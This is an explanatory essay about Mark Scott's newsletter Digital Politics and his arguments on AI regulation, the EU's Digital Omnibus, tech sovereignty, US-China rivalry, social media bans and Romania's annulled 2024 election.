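# Digital Politics, Mark Scott's newsletter on technology policy and AI

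## What is Digital Politics, and who writes it?

Digital Politics is an email newsletter about how governments regulate technology. Mark Scott, a London-based journalist and former chief technology correspondent at the news organisation POLITICO, has published it independently since 2024. He writes about artificial intelligence, social media, the market power of large technology companies, and the rivalry between governments in all these areas. One issue a month is free, and the others are for paying subscribers. In June 2026, *Digital Politics at 100* (Scott, 2026) put the total at just under 260,000 words over 100 issues and 22 months. That is about 2,600 words an issue and a little more than one issue a week.

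### From Digital Bridge to Digital Politics

Scott came to technology policy from business reporting. After earning degrees in international relations and environmental technology, he worked as a foreign correspondent for Bloomberg Businessweek, covering green technology, macroeconomics and European politics. He then spent almost a decade at The New York Times, according to the Atlantic Council, the Washington think tank that hired him in September 2024. He joined the Times as its European finance reporter after the 2008 financial crisis and later became its European technology correspondent, as European governments were starting to write rules for Silicon Valley companies.

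At POLITICO, Scott led the technology coverage and wrote *Digital Bridge*, a weekly newsletter on technology policy in Europe and the United States. In its tagline, POLITICO described the newsletter's intended readers as "global technology elites and political influencers". An issue typically covered several subjects, as in one headlined "EU-US digital reset — Washington does antitrust — Biden vs. Putin".

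During those years Scott also held a visiting fellowship at Brown University, where he studied how researchers and regulators could get data from social media companies. Brown's profile of the project, *Mark Scott*, records more than 50 interviews with health officials, policymakers, campaigners, company executives and academics on three continents. It also links to two POLITICO newsletters that drew on the work, one of them titled "I have a plan to fix social media". Scott was therefore already arguing for policies in the first person while he had an employer.

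Like Digital Bridge, Digital Politics comes out weekly, covers relations between Brussels and Washington, and opens with a chatty introduction followed by one-line summaries. In May 2025, Scott began *Can we fix the digital transatlantic relationship* with "Welcome back to Digital Bridge", presumably out of habit.

Scott now asks readers for money directly, whereas POLITICO published Digital Bridge as one of many products. He writes the newsletter alongside his Atlantic Council post and a part-time role as contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, an online magazine. Digital Politics also covers more of the world than Digital Bridge did. Scott regularly covers what he calls the Middle Powers, countries such as Brazil, South Korea and the United Kingdom that must deal with both the United States and China, although he concedes that he still focuses more on Western capitals.

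The first edition probably went out in August 2024, 22 months before the first days of June 2026. The issue numbers are consistent with that month. On November 18, 2024, Scott posted a link on Bluesky to an issue whose web address ends in 016. At one issue a week, number 1 would have appeared on August 5, though the pace was not perfectly even, since number 22 came only five weeks after number 16. Scott's anniversary edition doesn't give the first issue's exact date or subject. He recalls only that Donald Trump had yet to win the presidential election and that he started writing "to understand what was going on around me". By the autumn he was writing about the subjects he still covers. Number 15 dealt with the incoming leadership of the European Commission, and number 16 with AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models.

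### Schedule, price and sponsors

Paying subscribers receive at least one issue a week. In each free edition, Scott lists the previous month's other issues, usually with a one-line summary of each. He listed six in January 2025, four in June 2025 and four in May 2026. One summary from May 2026 covers Scott's calculation of what sovereign AI would cost a country, the failure of antitrust cases to weaken the biggest companies' hold on online advertising, and a forecast of government spending on AI. If free editions came out monthly from the start, about 22 of the first hundred issues were free, and readers who don't pay know the rest mainly from these summaries.

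Scott has occasionally departed from the schedule. In January 2025 he sent bonus "postcards" on digital policy in France, Germany and the United Kingdom. He used the label again in early 2026 for *Postcard from Brussels*, a regular free monthly edition that reported on the changed mood among EU policymakers.

To mark the hundredth issue, Scott offered a year's subscription for $80, a rate that new subscribers would keep permanently if they signed up by June 10, 2026. He called it a one-time rate, so the regular price is presumably higher, but he did not state it next to the offer. New subscribers get their first two weeks free. The newsletter appears to run on Ghost, a publishing platform for independent writers. Ghost's directory entry, *Welcome to Digital Politics*, lists Scott as the creator.

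In February 2025 Scott also looked for income beyond subscriptions, inviting anyone interested in "sponsoring or partnering with" the newsletter or the events he was organising that year to write to him. He had just held the first event, a London gathering called Marked As Urgent, with the writers of two other technology newsletters. Scott names no newsletter sponsor in the free editions of July 2025 and June 2026, though someone may have paid for an event or for space in a paid issue.

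The latest edition that can be confirmed is the hundredth. A permanent annual rate implies that Scott meant to continue for at least another year. On August 28, 2026, he was still covering the same subjects, but for Tech Policy Press, in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech* (Scott, 2026). That article does not show that the newsletter was still running, and the newsletter's status and form in December 2026 remain uncertain.

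### The laws and summits behind the coverage

Scott writes for people who follow technology policy for a living, and he rarely explains the three EU laws and the series of summits he mentions most often.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties according to the risk of each use of artificial intelligence, so a system for screening job applicants faces much stricter requirements than a spam filter. Its obligations were to take effect in stages, and Scott told readers in early 2025 that they would not all be in force until late 2026. Another EU law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the act in 2026 and postponed several deadlines.

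The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers how online platforms handle illegal content, systemic risks and transparency. The largest platforms must assess the risks their services create and submit to outside audits, and the first reports on both came out in November 2024. In July 2025 Scott, in *The Fake News Factory*, called online safety rules of this type "wonky, bureaucratic and cumbersome" requirements that platforms abide by their own policies against illegal content. The description works well as a reply to the people he was answering, who see the law as censorship or as a weapon against Russian disinformation. It is too narrow as a definition, because the risk assessments, and the access to data that Scott studied at Brown, go well beyond a platform's own policies.

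The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets common obligations in advance to limit how the largest technology companies may use their market power. Scott (2025), in *Postcard from London*, compared it with the British and American approaches. The British competition regulator first establishes that a company is dominant and then writes rules for that company alone, while the United States leaves the matter to the courts. Scott prefers the British design as a sensible middle way.

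The AI summits are intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in 2023, and Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Before the Paris meeting, the host of a Lawfare podcast said that safety was the common theme of the first two summits and that joint declarations were a key product. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, an analysis by a Washington think tank after Bletchley, listed the French summit for autumn 2024, but it took place in February 2025.

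### One free edition, part by part

*What you need to know about France's AI Action Summit* (Scott, 2025), a free edition about that Paris meeting, shows well how Scott builds an issue. Writing a few days beforehand, he opened with "Bonjour, mes amis!", told readers that he would be in Paris, and offered to meet them for coffee. He also announced a policy event in Washington with Katie Harbath, who writes the newsletter Anchor Change. Three one-line summaries followed the greeting, covering the summit, a proposal for European digital infrastructure, and a statistic on teenagers.

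The lead essay starts as a briefing. Scott gives the dates and the programme, with official sessions on governance, jobs and the environment on the first day and a second day for governments only. He quotes the French government's stated aims and compares the meeting with its two predecessors. In 2023, Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, had made the existential risk of AI the central topic. "Inclusivity" and "innovation" were added in Seoul, and safety was about to become a minor topic in Paris. Scott explains that the French were more worried that a few companies would control the technology and its underlying infrastructure, so they were interested in "public interest AI", meaning open and decentralised systems.

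Scott argues that the British summit may have dwelt too much on doomsday, but it at least brought governments, including China's, together to discuss a common danger. In his view, the French summit had become "a roadshow for Macron to drum up foreign direct investment". He points to the business day at Station F, a large Paris start-up centre, and the attention he expected the hosts to lavish on Mistral, France's best-known AI company. He allows, though, that France could be praised for building AI products on governance principles while others only talk about oversight.

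Scott makes forecasts throughout. He expected India to host the next summit in early 2026, which it did. He thought the closing statement would mention human rights, openness and regulation, and would be worth little. He also predicted that governments would give AI oversight lower priority during 2025 in the name of competitiveness, even in the EU and South Korea, which had already passed comprehensive AI laws.

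Readers can usually pick out Scott's forecasts because he marks them with phrases such as "my bet is" or "I would expect". His interpretations are harder to separate from his reporting. In one paragraph he recalls that President Emmanuel Macron tried to water down the AI Act at the last minute, then adds that Paris supports such legislation in public but "privately, it remains skeptical". Anyone can check what Macron did, but the remark about private skepticism is an inference about what French officials thought. It is plausible given Macron's record, though Scott gives no source for it. Throughout the essay he relies on published statements and his own long familiarity with the field, and he quotes no interviews.

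The list of January's issues and an invitation to subscribe interrupt the essay about a third of the way down. The "Chart of the week" follows the essay and is the weakest part of the edition. It presents a Pew Research Center survey of American teenagers. Scott claims in the opening summary that just under 20 percent of teenagers are "addicted" to YouTube and TikTok, but the text under the chart gives a figure of roughly 15 percent for near-constant use, which is not the same as addiction.

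The second essay argues against the "Euro stack", a proposal for digital infrastructure and services built and run within Europe. Scott reports that the economist Cristina Caffarra, a leading advocate, told a Brussels audience on January 31 that Europe was "a colony" of American technology and should buy European. Scott shares the worry about depending on a handful of companies but rejects the remedy. He argues that an earlier European attempt to build a rival to Google failed, and that private investors have had years to fund European alternatives and have not done so. Taxpayers would therefore have to fund them, and citizens might pay more for services they already have. He also doubts that the advocates would object to concentrated power if Meta were based in Paris.

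He also thinks they misread India's digital infrastructure programme, which he says opened up public data for new services rather than copying American products, though he admits he is no expert on it. He suggests combining the best of what other countries offer with locally made solutions. This suggestion is much vaguer than his objections, and he does not say who would pay for it either.

The edition closes with "What I'm reading", five links with a sentence or so on each. They include a report by the research company Graphika on Chinese operations that impersonated human rights groups, a law firm's guide to Trump's executive orders on AI, and the European Commission's new plan for competitiveness.

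The hundredth edition, published sixteen months later, still has the greeting, the list of paid issues, a chart and five links. Instead of two essays, it has five shorter ones, each about something Scott thinks he misjudged. For the chart, he had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, count the phrases he had used most often.

The July 2025 edition departs further from the pattern. Scott dropped the chart and devoted the issue to one long argument about online disinformation. He argued that domestic influencers, politicians and scammers now do more damage than foreign states. Near the end, he said he had drawn on his own research, what he understood "anecdotally" about how the platforms work, and conversations with policymakers, technology executives and other experts. He wrote that, because the companies disclose so little about their systems, his account was "my own imagining".

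## What does Scott argue about AI rules and the contest over AI?

Scott's main argument about AI policy is that governments have neglected rules for AI because they have come to treat it as a source of growth and power. He made this argument before the Paris summit of February 2025, and much of his later writing on AI extends or corrects it. He does not campaign for strict AI rules, though. He thinks the British worried too much about catastrophe, and he is at least as critical of Europeans who want to replace American technology with their own.

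### Safety after Bletchley

In the Paris edition, Scott called AI safety "an also-ran concept" for the French hosts and forecast that even the EU and South Korea would delay AI oversight to stay competitive. He leaves his reasoning mostly implicit, but presumably countries competing for the same investors don't want to have the heaviest rules. He had expected little of the summit's closing statement, and it mattered even less after the United States and Britain refused to sign it. A year later, he was similarly critical of the Indian summit, describing it as "more trade show than policymaking".

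Scott thinks that in 2023 Rishi Sunak's British government had "fallen completely" for the belief that AI's threat to human existence was the main long-term risk, though he credits it with bringing China into the discussion. He therefore does not think the French spoiled a good British idea.

Scott was blunter by October 2025, when he wrote in *Looking beyond the AI hype* that the "fixation on AI" among governments and funders was a mistake. He contrasted the "near-and-present harms" of social media with "alarmism" about an existential threat. He had a stake in this comparison because he was promoting a report he had co-written, which asked funders to pay for researchers' access to social media data at a time when many philanthropies were moving their money to AI.

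Scott complains that officials who plan for a speculative existential risk have less time for a present danger. He doesn't argue in either edition that the existential risk is small, and he doesn't discuss how likely researchers think it is or what tests of advanced models have found. His complaint is a good reason to fund research on social media, but it only counts against work on AI safety if the existential risk is remote, which is the point in dispute.

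*The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, gives a more favourable account of the British effort. It credits Britain with a new kind of institution, the AI safety institute, and describes an international report on AI safety by 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Thirty countries, including China and the United States, had representatives on the report's advisory panel. The experts sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They counted loss of control over AI as a malfunction, along with unreliability and bias. The systemic risks include market concentration, a worry that Scott associates with Paris. The work that followed Bletchley was broader than the doomsday talk he remembers from the summit. But the post also describes a sharp turn in British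 policy since then, which fits his account of governments losing interest.

### The forecast of delay

Scott kept returning to the forecast during 2025. In May, he wrote in *A shift away from AI rulemaking* that the drive to regulate AI had given way to a desire to use it for economic benefit and national security. The next month, *Platform governance* (Scott, 2025) included a timeline of AI governance around the world by Sacha Alanoca and other researchers at Stanford and Harvard. He describes it as showing a steady stream of measures until 2025, when most new entries were White House executive orders, including one that revoked an earlier American commitment to AI safeguards.

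The chart is weaker evidence than Scott suggests. He used it to show that oversight had slowed "over the last two years", but a steady stream of new measures until 2025 means the slowdown had lasted about five months. The researchers also counted non-binding "soft laws", not just statutes, so a drop in the total could partly reflect fewer government declarations.

Better evidence came in November, when the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission wanted to reduce administrative burdens and make the EU more competitive, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Scott had predicted the proposed delay and the reason for it nine months earlier.

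The proposal then moved quickly. Negotiators for the EU institutions agreed on a text on May 7, 2026, which Inside Privacy's *Digital Omnibus on AI* calls the first set of amendments to the AI Act. Parliament voted for it on June 16. Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (2026) reported that the Council had formally adopted it, and the law came into force in July.

The main change delays the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. Companies were due to comply from August 2026. The Commission originally proposed giving them 16 more months, until December 2, 2027, according to Linklaters' *EU Digital Omnibus*. The final law keeps December 2027 for stand-alone systems but gives companies until August 2028 where the AI is part of a product that other EU safety laws already cover, such as a machine or a medical device.

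Scott was right about the EU's direction and stated motive, though "back burner" was a little strong for 2025, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began to apply that August as planned. His record on South Korea is more mixed. The country's AI law took effect in January 2026, but the government promised companies a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

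Scott has been imprecise about what the Omnibus did. In January 2026 he wrote of the "soon to be pared-back AI Act". In June he wrote that the EU had "rolled back" its approach and, a few paragraphs later, that Western countries were "pressing pause" on AI legislation. A rollback would reduce the duties of a company that builds hiring software, whereas a pause only delays them.

Specialists disagree over which description fits. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only bought time when it should have cut excessive demands on high-risk systems. *AI Omnibus* (2026), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil liberties group, says negotiators rejected some of the most dangerous proposals but still weakened safeguards that had not yet begun to apply. "Pause" seems the better word for the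 high-risk deadlines, which are the largest change, but it doesn't cover the simplified requirements and new prohibitions that Inside Privacy also lists.

Accounts also differ on why the EU did it. In *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, the Polish Institute of International Affairs blames pressure from the US government and American technology companies. Scott told subscribers in December 2025 that the EU was not changing its stance on technology because of the United States. In March 2026, after two weeks of conversations in Brussels, he attributed the new mood to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, the dominance of the centre-right European People's Party, and the greater urgency of Ukraine and trade. The timing supports his explanation, because Draghi's report came out before Donald Trump returned to office, but American pressure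 may still have affected how far the EU went.

### The Euro stack and the price of sovereignty

A month after attacking the Euro stack in the Paris edition, Scott set out the economics behind his criticism in *Rethinking tech sovereignty*. He divided supporters of tech sovereignty into two camps. One would spend public money on national champions that use local data and skills and then compete to become global giants. The other would have each country specialise in what it can sell to the world, as Taiwan and South Korea do with microchips, and buy the rest from abroad. Scott prefers specialisation, mainly because it is cheaper. A government that brings manufacturing home pays more for what other countries make faster and more cheaply, and he expects consumers to bear the cost, at least in the short term.

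He also fears wider damage from rules that require companies to keep citizens' data within a country's borders, which Russia, Nigeria, India and China have in some form. Such rules make trade harder and, in his view, start to cut the country off from the world order. He would rather have open markets under rights-based rules, with governments free to intervene when technology companies undermine the rule of law. He points out that finance and pharmaceuticals already work this way.

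Scott's own examples suggest that the choice between specialising and funding national champions is less clear-cut than he makes it. Taiwan's government put up almost half the founding capital of TSMC, the company the island's chip industry depends on, and South Korea's chipmakers also grew up with heavy state support. Both countries achieved the specialisation he admires partly by funding the sort of champion he warns against. This weakens his claim that public money will produce only "clunky" champions, though it doesn't make every national champion a good investment.

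By March 2026 Scott was reporting that the policy he opposed had become an EU priority. Officials were discussing public money for European alternatives to American social media. Some of the doubts he heard in Brussels resembled his own. Defence officials feared that removing Amazon's cloud services would create new vulnerabilities, and fiscal hawks thought that paying established European industrial companies to replace them would be poor value.

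Later that month, *Digital sovereignty* presented polling Scott had worked on with YouGov, which surveyed just over 1,000 people in each of Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland. About 62 percent liked the idea of replacing American data storage, video conferencing and payment systems with European ones. Support was 67 percent in Italy and 49 percent in Poland. Respondents were split on whether such a switch was realistic, with 41 percent saying no and 40 percent saying yes.

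Scott called the 41 percent a majority, "albeit only just", and said it should worry EU leaders. Forty-one percent is not a majority, and a one-point lead in a survey of about 5,000 people is too small to distinguish from a tie. In any case, the public's guess about what is feasible is weak evidence. A more useful result is that 89 percent of French respondents had heard little or nothing about their government's plan to replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams by 2027. Meta sponsored this issue and Microsoft sponsored the one on the two camps, although Scott had already made the same case in the Paris edition.

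Cristina Caffarra, the economist whose "colony" speech had provoked Scott, answered most of these objections in July 2026 without naming him. Nearly 500 companies support her group, the EuroStack Initiative Foundation. Caffarra (2026), in *The ‘Sovereignty’ Narratives That Don’t Help Europe*, denies that she wants protectionism or a complete European copy of American infrastructure. A Bertelsmann foundation study had estimated that such a copy would cost €300 billion. She thinks it would cost more and that the plan is a "non starter" anyway. She wants to raise the share of European demand that European suppliers meet, one contract at a time.

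Caffarra wants private investors to fund European alternatives: "This must be a private initiative or bust." Scott had objected that private capital had years to do so and didn't. Caffarra replies that European savings went to American funds because European start-ups could not sell enough at home. She says this is changing as buyers begin to switch. Her examples include Airbus, which has chosen the French cloud provider Scaleway.

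This answers Scott's objection to a like-for-like copy and partly answers his concern about prices, since customers can refuse a European service they find too expensive. Caffarra is less convincing on funding. A few large contracts don't show that private money will follow at scale, and she herself notes that European venture funds get a third of their money from government bodies, compared with 4 percent in the United States. Scott's March postcard had included a ranking by Leevi Saari, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, that put the French state's investment bank first among the investors most central to deals in European AI start-ups.

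Caffarra also partly confirms Scott's suspicion that Euro stack supporters wouldn't mind a dominant Meta if it were based in Paris. She writes that the purpose is "value capture and growth", not democracy or European values. That is a respectable purpose for industrial policy, but it gives no assurance that European champions would be easier to restrain than American ones.

Scott made his own estimate of what sovereign AI would cost in May 2026, but he kept the figure for paying subscribers.

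### The United States, China and the countries in between

Two of the five misjudgements Scott listed in the hundredth edition concern AI. After Trump's election in November 2024, Scott had predicted a "digital Cold War". He thought Washington would extend its export controls on advanced technology to hold China back, and that the Middle Powers would have to reconcile American hostility to China with their own need to deal with it.

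By June 2026, Scott was describing a less orderly contest over AI. The US government had allowed Nvidia, at the company's urging, to sell some of its advanced chips to China, but American bureaucracy and Chinese reluctance to depend on the chips had stalled the sales. On May 30, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth said in Singapore that relations with China were the best in many years. The next day, the Commerce Department moved to close a loophole through which Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries might have bought such chips.

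After the May summit in Beijing, Trump said he and Xi Jinping had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", and China's foreign ministry then announced that the two countries had agreed to a dialogue on AI, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*.

Scott now calls American policy "managed incoherence", explaining that he had wrongly assumed Washington's policy was coordinated. The episodes he cites show incoherence, but not that anyone is managing it. The new label is also much harder to test than the old one, because a concession to Beijing and a crackdown the next day both count as evidence for it. His conclusion about the Middle Powers is more useful. A consistently hostile America would have given its allies a common line to follow. Instead, more than 20 national leaders visited China in the first five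 months of 2026, and many of them also went to Washington.

Those visits do not fit well with a forecast he had made five months earlier. In *What will happen in tech policy during 2026?*, Scott (2026) expected Washington to promote an American "AI Stack" abroad. It would tie trade and tariff deals to promises not to pass comprehensive AI laws, and the Commerce Department would help finance other governments' purchases from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. Countries would then probably have to "pick a side".

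Some of this was already under way. In July 2025 Trump had ordered the Commerce Department to set up an export programme for American AI packages, with federal financing, and in December Scott had written about how Washington was linking digital policy to new trade deals. Scott also made the bolder prediction that governments would trade away their right to regulate AI, but he gives no example of one that did in his free editions of March and June 2026. When he returned to the threat of tariffs on Europe in March, he expected American trade investigators to target the EU's competition rules and national taxes on digital services, and he did not mention the AI Act. His forecast about AI laws therefore remains unconfirmed, and his own account of leaders visiting both capitals seems to weaken his prediction that countries would have to choose between them.

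### AI rules outside the West, and in Washington

In his other correction, Scott admits to "a bias toward Western digital policymaking" and says that while he was following the retreat from AI rules in Brussels, London and Washington, he missed a growing body of AI legislation elsewhere. He gives three examples. Brazil's bill resembles the EU's original approach, with duties that depend on risk, assessments by companies, and several regulators for different uses. Japan combines public money for research with voluntary guidelines. Its regulators can ask companies for information and publicly shame those that don't cooperate, but cannot fine them. Singapore has published a framework for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and hopes other countries will adopt its technical standards.

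Scott's examples from Brazil, Japan and Singapore are too weak to support his heading, "The era of AI regulation is not over". Brazil had not enacted its bill, and the Japanese and Singaporean measures are largely voluntary, as he concedes. South Korea would have been a stronger example because its law is binding, but he left it out, even though he had cited it in the Paris edition.

In the same essay, Scott claims that AI rulemaking in Western capitals "has taken a back seat", but this needed qualifying almost at once. Around the time he published it, Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary scheme for government testing of the most advanced models. The order also gave the government early access to models with strong hacking abilities, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported. Trump had pulled the order the week before, but senior officials revived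 it despite resistance from David Sacks, who had led the attempts to stop it. A voluntary scheme is not the sort of "hard-nosed" rule Scott had in mind, but the White House was plainly paying attention to the safety of advanced AI again.

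## How does he judge platform rules and the transatlantic dispute over them?

Scott wants firmer rules for social media than for AI. His first demand is a law requiring companies to open their platforms to independent scrutiny, including by giving researchers access to data. In July 2025 he wrote that "no one has a clue about what happens on these platforms". He meant mainly how their recommender systems, which choose what each user sees, treat ordinary posts, paid advertising and attempts at manipulation.

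Scott also wants safety built into the design of platforms for all users. In his December 2025 edition, *The complicated world of kids' online safety*, he called for limits on who can contact people online and bans on the worst data collection. He asked why lawmakers accept addictive feeds and data profiling for adults if they think these harm children. His answer is that the companies' lobbying has made general rules a "political dead-end", while opponents find it harder to call child protection censorship.

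The DSA already gives researchers a right to some platform data, but companies don't always honour it. Quaritsch writes in *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* that X continues to refuse researchers' requests for data on elections, despite losing in court and being fined €40 million. Researchers in the EU and Britain are still better off than those in most of the world, where companies comply more selectively, according to Political Communication Report's *Letter from the Editor* (2026).

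On design, "dead-end" now looks too pessimistic for Europe. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported a preliminary finding by the European Commission that TikTok's endless scroll breaches the DSA. TikTok called the finding "categorically false". A second preliminary finding, in November 2026, concerned feeds that keep showing people more of the same distressing material. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* mentions the danger to vulnerable adults as well as minors. Neither finding is final, but a redesign of the feed could protect users of any age, which is close to what Scott wants.

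### Bans for under-16s

Scott opposes banning minors from social media. In the hundredth edition, he wrote that there is "almost no evidence" that bans achieve what politicians want, and admitted he had wrongly expected governments to wait for evidence.

Australia's social media ban for under-16s, which took effect on December 10, 2025, is the main test of such bans. Around 61 percent of teenagers were still using restricted platforms months later, according to Robeco's investor newsletter *Go play outside*. The journalist Mathew Ingram finds no real evidence that the ban protects children from online harm. *Why an under 16s social media ban won't improve online safety* (Almeida-Amir and Vromen, 2026) argues that blanket bans don't meaningfully protect young people and that governments should involve them in making policy.

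Scott's claim holds up, but it proves less than he suggests. No country had enforced a ban like Australia's before, so there could hardly have been evidence that one worked. The 61 percent figure is about enforcement and doesn't show how many teenagers used the platforms before the ban, or whether those who stopped are better off. A few months is also too short to expect much change in mental health. Scott was more careful in January 2026, when he said it was too early to judge Australia and that the new restrictions would at least provide a live test of which protections work.

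The case for bans rests on precaution. The University of Sydney's *To age-gate or not to age-gate?* lists neurological and psychological harms that researchers have associated with heavy use by teenagers. The National's *Children on social media are not users to be monetised* (2026) describes a worldwide movement that treats access as a matter of child safety and public health, as well as free expression. These associations don't show that social media caused the harm, since unhappy teenagers may spend more time online. But a parent could reasonably reply that the companies hold much of the data that would settle the question. Scott complains that they refuse independent scrutiny, and that refusal helps them if governments must wait for good evidence.

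His privacy objection is stronger because it doesn't depend on how the Australian experiment turns out. A ban requires checking everyone's age, including adults', and he expects companies to mishandle or leak some of the identity documents and facial images they collect. Clements (2026), in *We are giving Big Tech what they want*, similarly warns that bans encourage untrustworthy companies to gather more biometric and official data. Index on Censorship's *Governments should be protecting free expression not banning social media* (2026) adds that Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, announced Britain's ban without mentioning any harm to free expression.

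That announcement came in June 2026, within weeks of Scott's prediction that Britain and several EU countries would adopt or outline bans by the end of the year. He underestimated the politics for two years but now understands them well. He thinks a ban is attractive, whatever the evidence, because parents are frightened and people distrust the companies.

### What happened in Romania

Romania's 2024 presidential election is the best test of Scott's judgement on platform rules, because he took a firm position early and later revised it. Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, won the first round on November 24 with nearly 23 percent of the vote. On December 4 the president declassified intelligence files alleging a covert campaign to support Georgescu. The Constitutional Court then annulled the result 48 hours before the run-off.

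Scott posted on Bluesky on December 3 that there was "no evidence that Georgescu was artificially amplified on TikTok" to win. After the annulment, he argued in his December 9 edition, "We don't know what happened in Romania", that little evidence supported the accusations of foreign interference. He thought it would be a mistake to use the DSA to find out what had happened, as many people wanted to do.

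Others thought the law was meant for exactly this. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, told Context that Romania was a "litmus test" and that the DSA gave Europe a real opportunity to establish the facts. The Commission opened a case against TikTok on December 17. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said the EU must act "swiftly and firmly" whenever it suspects foreign interference in an election (Fortune, 2024). Some Romanians thought Brussels had done too little. Two days after the vote, 21 civil society groups criticised the Commission and the Romanian regulator for failing to engage properly with the platforms during the campaign, according to DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections*.

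Schaake and Scott want much the same thing, a factual account of how platforms influence voters. A formal DSA case is one of the few ways to make a company hand over the information this requires, so Scott's opposition to it is surprising. He explained his position best in May 2025, when he accepted that the DSA covers elections and that Brussels was not trying to change the result. But he feared that opening a case straight after an annulled vote would make it look that way, and would help people who call the law a tool of censorship. Two months later he blamed von der Leyen for presenting the DSA almost exclusively as a weapon against Russian interference. His objection is mainly to the political damage the investigation could do. That worry is reasonable, but he never explains how else anyone could get the facts.

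In the hundredth edition, Scott conceded that he had been wrong "to a degree". He had underestimated the scale and sophistication of the covert operation, which he now thought probably had ties to the Kremlin. He changed his mind because TikTok had disclosed a network of about 27,200 fake accounts promoting Georgescu and a far-right party, and because the declassified files described accounts that had been dormant for years and suddenly became active weeks before the vote.

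The files are an odd reason for a change of mind, because they were already public when he wrote his December 2024 edition. In May 2025 he summarised them, including their claims of 85,000 cyberattacks and of Telegram channels that gave supporters messages to post on TikTok, but still called the case against Georgescu "unsubstantiated". Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025), a hostile analysis of the files, similarly found no evidence of Russian interference in them. However, DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024), from a research group at the Atlantic Council, where Scott works, pointed to spikes in activity on both services before Georgescu's rise.

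TikTok's disclosure is better evidence, since the company had reason to play the operation down. According to VSquare, the network had 27,217 accounts and 70,800 followers in total, fewer than three per account. It used a provider of fake engagement and mainly posted comments. Other people's audiences would also have seen those comments, so the follower count probably understates the network's reach. Because the network used a provider, it is unclear who paid for the operation.

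The direct accusations against Russia come from Romanian officials, whom Scott doesn't cite in his correction. The prosecutor general said in September 2025 that Russia had orchestrated a large-scale hybrid war around the vote (Romania Insider, *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says*, 2025). President Nicușor Dan, who won the repeated election in May 2025, has claimed solid proof. But he still hadn't published the detailed report promised during the campaign when Green European Journal's *The unfinished story of Romania’s annulled election* appeared, nearly two years after the annulment. "Likely" therefore seems about right for the link to Russia.

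Scott has not withdrawn his view that TikTok's effect on the result is unproven, or that EU officials "rushed headlong into a national political mess". He is still right on the first point. Reuters Institute's *Romania* (2025) states as fact that a disinformation campaign, public spending before the election and external interference led to Georgescu's victory, but we can't infer from the existence of a campaign how many votes it changed. Quaritsch finds the available data too incomplete even to determine whether the platforms broke the law.

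The covert accounts may not have been the only problem either. Before the 2025 vote, the campaign group Global Witness found that TikTok showed disproportionately far-right content to users who had started with balanced interests. Barna and Vasile-Voiculescu (2025) put the finding to the Commission in *Inquiry on DSA enforcement*. Scott had written earlier that month that TikTok's role in the new election was not significant compared with other ways of reaching voters. If Global Witness is right, TikTok's recommender system deserves more attention than he gave it.

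On the second point, the Commission's slowness gives Scott some support. A University of Oxford (2025) commentary complained that the Commission had still not issued its conclusions after five months. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) reported that the Commission was still collecting facts in January 2026, and that two Romanian members of the European Parliament called its response "unacceptably slow". In October a Commission spokesman was still explaining that the aim was not to decide who should win an election, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). The delay is a reason to give the investigators more staff or a deadline, but it does not show that the Commission was wrong to open the case.

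### AI-made election content

Scott also changed his mind about AI in elections, this time becoming more alarmed. In 2024 he wrote a series of stories urging people to calm down about its effect on that year's many elections, but in January 2026 he said "it's time to freak out".

His main evidence was a report by the advocacy group Reset Tech on AI-generated fake videos attacking Starmer. In 2025 more than 150 YouTube channels, with 5.3 million followers between them, produced roughly 56,000 of these videos, which drew almost 1.2 billion views, or about 21,000 each. The figures show that this material has become cheap to make and that many people click on it, but not what viewers believed or how many of them could vote in Britain.

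Scott still doubted that AI would unfairly decide any election in 2026, because people have complicated reasons for voting as they do. He feared that constant fakery would gradually lead some voters to doubt everything they see online. He expected the US midterms to be "the AI slop election cycle", mostly because American law does little to stop fakes from spreading.

By May he had shifted again, arguing in a paid edition, according to his summary, that the greatest challenge to the midterms was the use of AI to profile voters rather than to create deepfakes. Profiling is harder to detect than a fake video because it happens out of public view, which also connects it to his older complaint about closed platforms.

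A month after the November 3 vote, it is unclear whether either warning was justified. A count of fake videos would test only the prediction about volume. Testing his real fear is much harder, because researchers would need to show that voters' trust fell and that AI-made content caused it.

### Washington, Brussels and the threat of tariffs

Much of Scott's fear about how the DSA looks from outside concerns Washington. In May 2025 he called US-EU relations on technology the worst he had seen in 20 years. Readers had asked him for something more constructive than criticism, so he proposed cooperation on competition policy, child safety and technical standards. On competition, he saw growing agreement that some Silicon Valley companies had abused their dominance. Work on standards, such as those for mobile networks, would keep officials talking while their political leaders argued. He ruled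 out going around the White House to work with state governors, because few foreign governments would risk it.

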